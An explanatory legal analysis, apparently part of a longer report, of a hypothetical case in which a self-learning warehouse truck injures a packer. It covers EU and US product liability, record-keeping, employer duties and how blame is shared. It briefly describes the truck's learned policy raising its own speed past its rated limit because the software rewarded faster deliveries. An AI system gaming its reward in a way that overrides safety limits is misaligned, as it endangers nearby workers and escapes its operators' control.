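The packer must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. She has no access to the truck's software, but suppose a colleague's phone video shows the truck covering the 9 m between two posts in five seconds. That is 1.8 m/s, above the top speed of 1.2 m/s listed in the manual.

This probably makes her claim plausible enough for her to ask a court to order the maker to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form she can understand, and the maker may have to compile new documents. A chart of the truck's top speed each week would be far more useful to her than a file of model weights.

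The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle exploding in ordinary use. A truck that delivers faster than before is doing what its software rewarded, so it is doubtful that the malfunction ground applies.

Arguing a breach of the Machinery Regulation is more promising. Section 1.2.3 of Annex III, which applies to all kinds of machinery, allows a machine in automatic mode to change its operating conditions without human intervention only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The truck seems to have breached that rule by raising its own speed until it could no longer stop in time.

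The packer can also rely on a presumption if the case is too technical for her to prove. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Whether the learned behaviour caused the injury could depend on a few centimetres. If she had stepped out 0.5 m in front of the truck instead of 1.2 m, even a truck travelling at the assessed speed would have hit her at about 1.1 m/s, so the maker could argue that she would have broken her leg anyway. She could answer that the truck hit her at 1.8 m/s, before its brakes acted, with nearly three times the energy, and that it would not have passed her bench on its original route. To settle this, the court would need to know where she and the truck were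 at each moment.

Businesses worry about how courts will apply the presumptions. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show that a case is too difficult to prove, but the law firm Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this.

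### Which records survive

The Machinery Regulation requires some of the records the packer needs, but the periods do not match her deadlines:

| Record or deadline | Period | In the packer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year from collection | Until 1 June 2030 |
| Log of a safety software version uploaded in September 2027 | Five years from upload | Until September 2032 |
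| Evidence of changes to the installed software | None stated | Uncertain |
| Starting a claim | Three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the liable company | 1 June 2032 at the earliest |

The data that best shows what the truck detected and when it braked may therefore disappear two years before her time to sue runs out. The one-year rule may not even cover the policy that chose the route and speed. The version log has a similar gap, since it covers only uploads and so misses any changes a truck makes by retraining itself on board.

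Makers keep the data and the log "exclusively" for national authorities, so the packer has no right to them under the Machinery Regulation and depends on the disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive. A maker could argue that "exclusively" also stops a court from ordering disclosure. That argument seems weak, because those rules cover any relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal and make no exception for such records.

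If the records are stored on the truck, the packer would have to get them from her employer, which owns the truck but is not the defendant in a claim against the maker. The legislators left disclosure by third parties to national law. The maker also cannot hand over an old learned policy that nobody kept. If the law required the truck to log its operation but it could not, the court must presume a defect. But if the maker overwrote a policy that no rule required it to keep, the packer would have to rely on the presumption for cases that are too difficult to prove.

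### What the employer has to do

Employers have their own duties under European Union law. The general directive on safety at work requires them to evaluate the risks they cannot avoid and to adjust their protective measures as circumstances change. *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) requires them to choose work equipment that suits the workplace, consider any hazards it adds there, and maintain it so that it continues to comply with the law. Employers must also tell workers about changes to nearby equipment that affect them, even if they do not use it. The packer's employer should therefore have told her about the truck's new route, but it could do so only if it had noticed the change.

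The inspection rules are poorly suited to a machine that learns. An employer must arrange periodic inspections of equipment that may deteriorate dangerously, and a special inspection after exceptional events such as modification work, an accident or a long period out of use. Nobody had worked on the truck before it hit the packer, and nothing on it had worn out. The listed events are only examples, so an employer that knew about the new speed could hardly ignore it, but learning is harder to notice than an accident.

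More frequent checks would help. If an inspector visits every six months, and the truck may become unsafe on any day between visits, it will run unsafely for three months on average, or about 9,000 trips at 100 trips a day, before anyone can find out. A supervisor who checked the truck's top speed every week would find out after 350 trips on average. The maker would also need to tell the supervisor which speed is too high.

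Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, the employer's failings, as those of a third party, do not reduce what the maker owes the packer. The court may reduce her compensation only for her own fault or that of someone for whom she is responsible. National law determines whether the maker can then recover part of the money from the employer, and whether the packer can sue her employer at all. Many countries compensate injured workers through compulsory insurance and restrict lawsuits against employers.

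### The same accident in the United States

In the United States, workers' compensation would usually pay the packer's medical bills and part of her lost wages without proof of fault. In return, she generally could not sue her employer, so a claim against the truck's maker would be her main way to get full damages.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, it usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative design could have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. They regard this as one possible way to apply the broader European test of what the public may expect. The alternative design for the truck could be a speed limiter. If the limiter costs $200 and would prevent one $500,000 injury for every 1,000 trucks, it saves $500 in injury costs per truck, and leaving it out looks unreasonable. If it cost $2,000, the maker would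 have a better defence, even though the packer's injury would be the same.

In a 1957 case that Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite, an American court reasoned that a human driver, however efficient, is not a mechanical robot that could have avoided hitting a pedestrian who crossed badly. The legal scholar David Vladeck took this to imply that an autonomous vehicle would have to meet a standard of safety, while a human driver has to meet only a standard of care.

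The packer's lawyers could probably get evidence more easily, because American courts allow broad requests for documents before trial, including from an employer that is not a party to the case. The hazard analysis could also matter more, because in many states a jury can add punitive damages if a company knew of a danger and ignored it. A maker that listed the hazard and did nothing could therefore pay far more than the cost of the injury.

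The employer's duty is narrower in the United States than in Europe. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm, but no general federal rule requires a written risk assessment. Everyone recognises that moving trucks can hit people, so an employer's argument that nobody had recognised the truck's new behaviour would not be very strong.

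### The maker, the owner or both

The case for making the maker pay is partly about fairness. In the preamble to the Directive, the European Union's legislators call liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The maker also chose the reward and the length of the scanner's field, and it could protect people in every warehouse that uses the truck by changing either. A packer could not have changed them, and a small warehouse would struggle to.

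There is also a case for making the owner pay. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that strict liability rests on the principle that someone who is allowed to use a dangerous thing for their own purposes should bear the loss when it hurts somebody. The warehouse gained from every quick delivery and could see where the truck went. This argument is strongest when the maker could not have discovered the danger, but the maker profited from the truck too. Holding the machine responsible is a weaker option. An expert group set up by the Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems do not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations can answer for the harm.

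Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, want responsibility to rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy new technology, not with workers. Sharing responsibility makes sense for a learning machine such as a truck, because the maker knows its stopping distance and the owner knows where it drives. If only one of them had to pay for harm, the other would have less reason to take precautions, such as the maker fitting a speed limiter or the owner checking the truck's speed.

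An injured person should not have to work out how much each party contributed, and the Directive removes that burden when the parties are manufacturers. If another company supplied the truck's defective learning software, the packer can claim the full amount from either that company or the truck maker, and the two then divide the cost. The truck maker may agree by contract not to pass the cost on to a small software firm, but the agreement cannot reduce what the packer receives. These rules do not cover her employer unless it also counts as a manufacturer.

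A second directive, the AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped with claims against the employer. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some against companies that use AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 the socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Another socialist MEP, Brando Benifei, told Jahangir (2026) in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply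 chain.

Neither argument fits the truck very well. Van Sparrentak's comparison describes what the Product Liability Directive already provides for machinery, since the truck's maker is liable in much the same way as the maker of a charger. Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act mainly sets rules for preventing harm, not for compensating people, and that most of it no longer applies directly to machinery. The clearest gap is in claims against a company that uses a learning machine carelessly, where the packer would have to prove fault under national law without the new presumptions.

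She could also find that nobody is liable, if the maker proves that no one could have discovered the defect and the employer did everything the law required. Article 8 of the Directive allows countries to pay victims from a compensation scheme in such cases, preferably without using public money, but does not oblige them to set one up.
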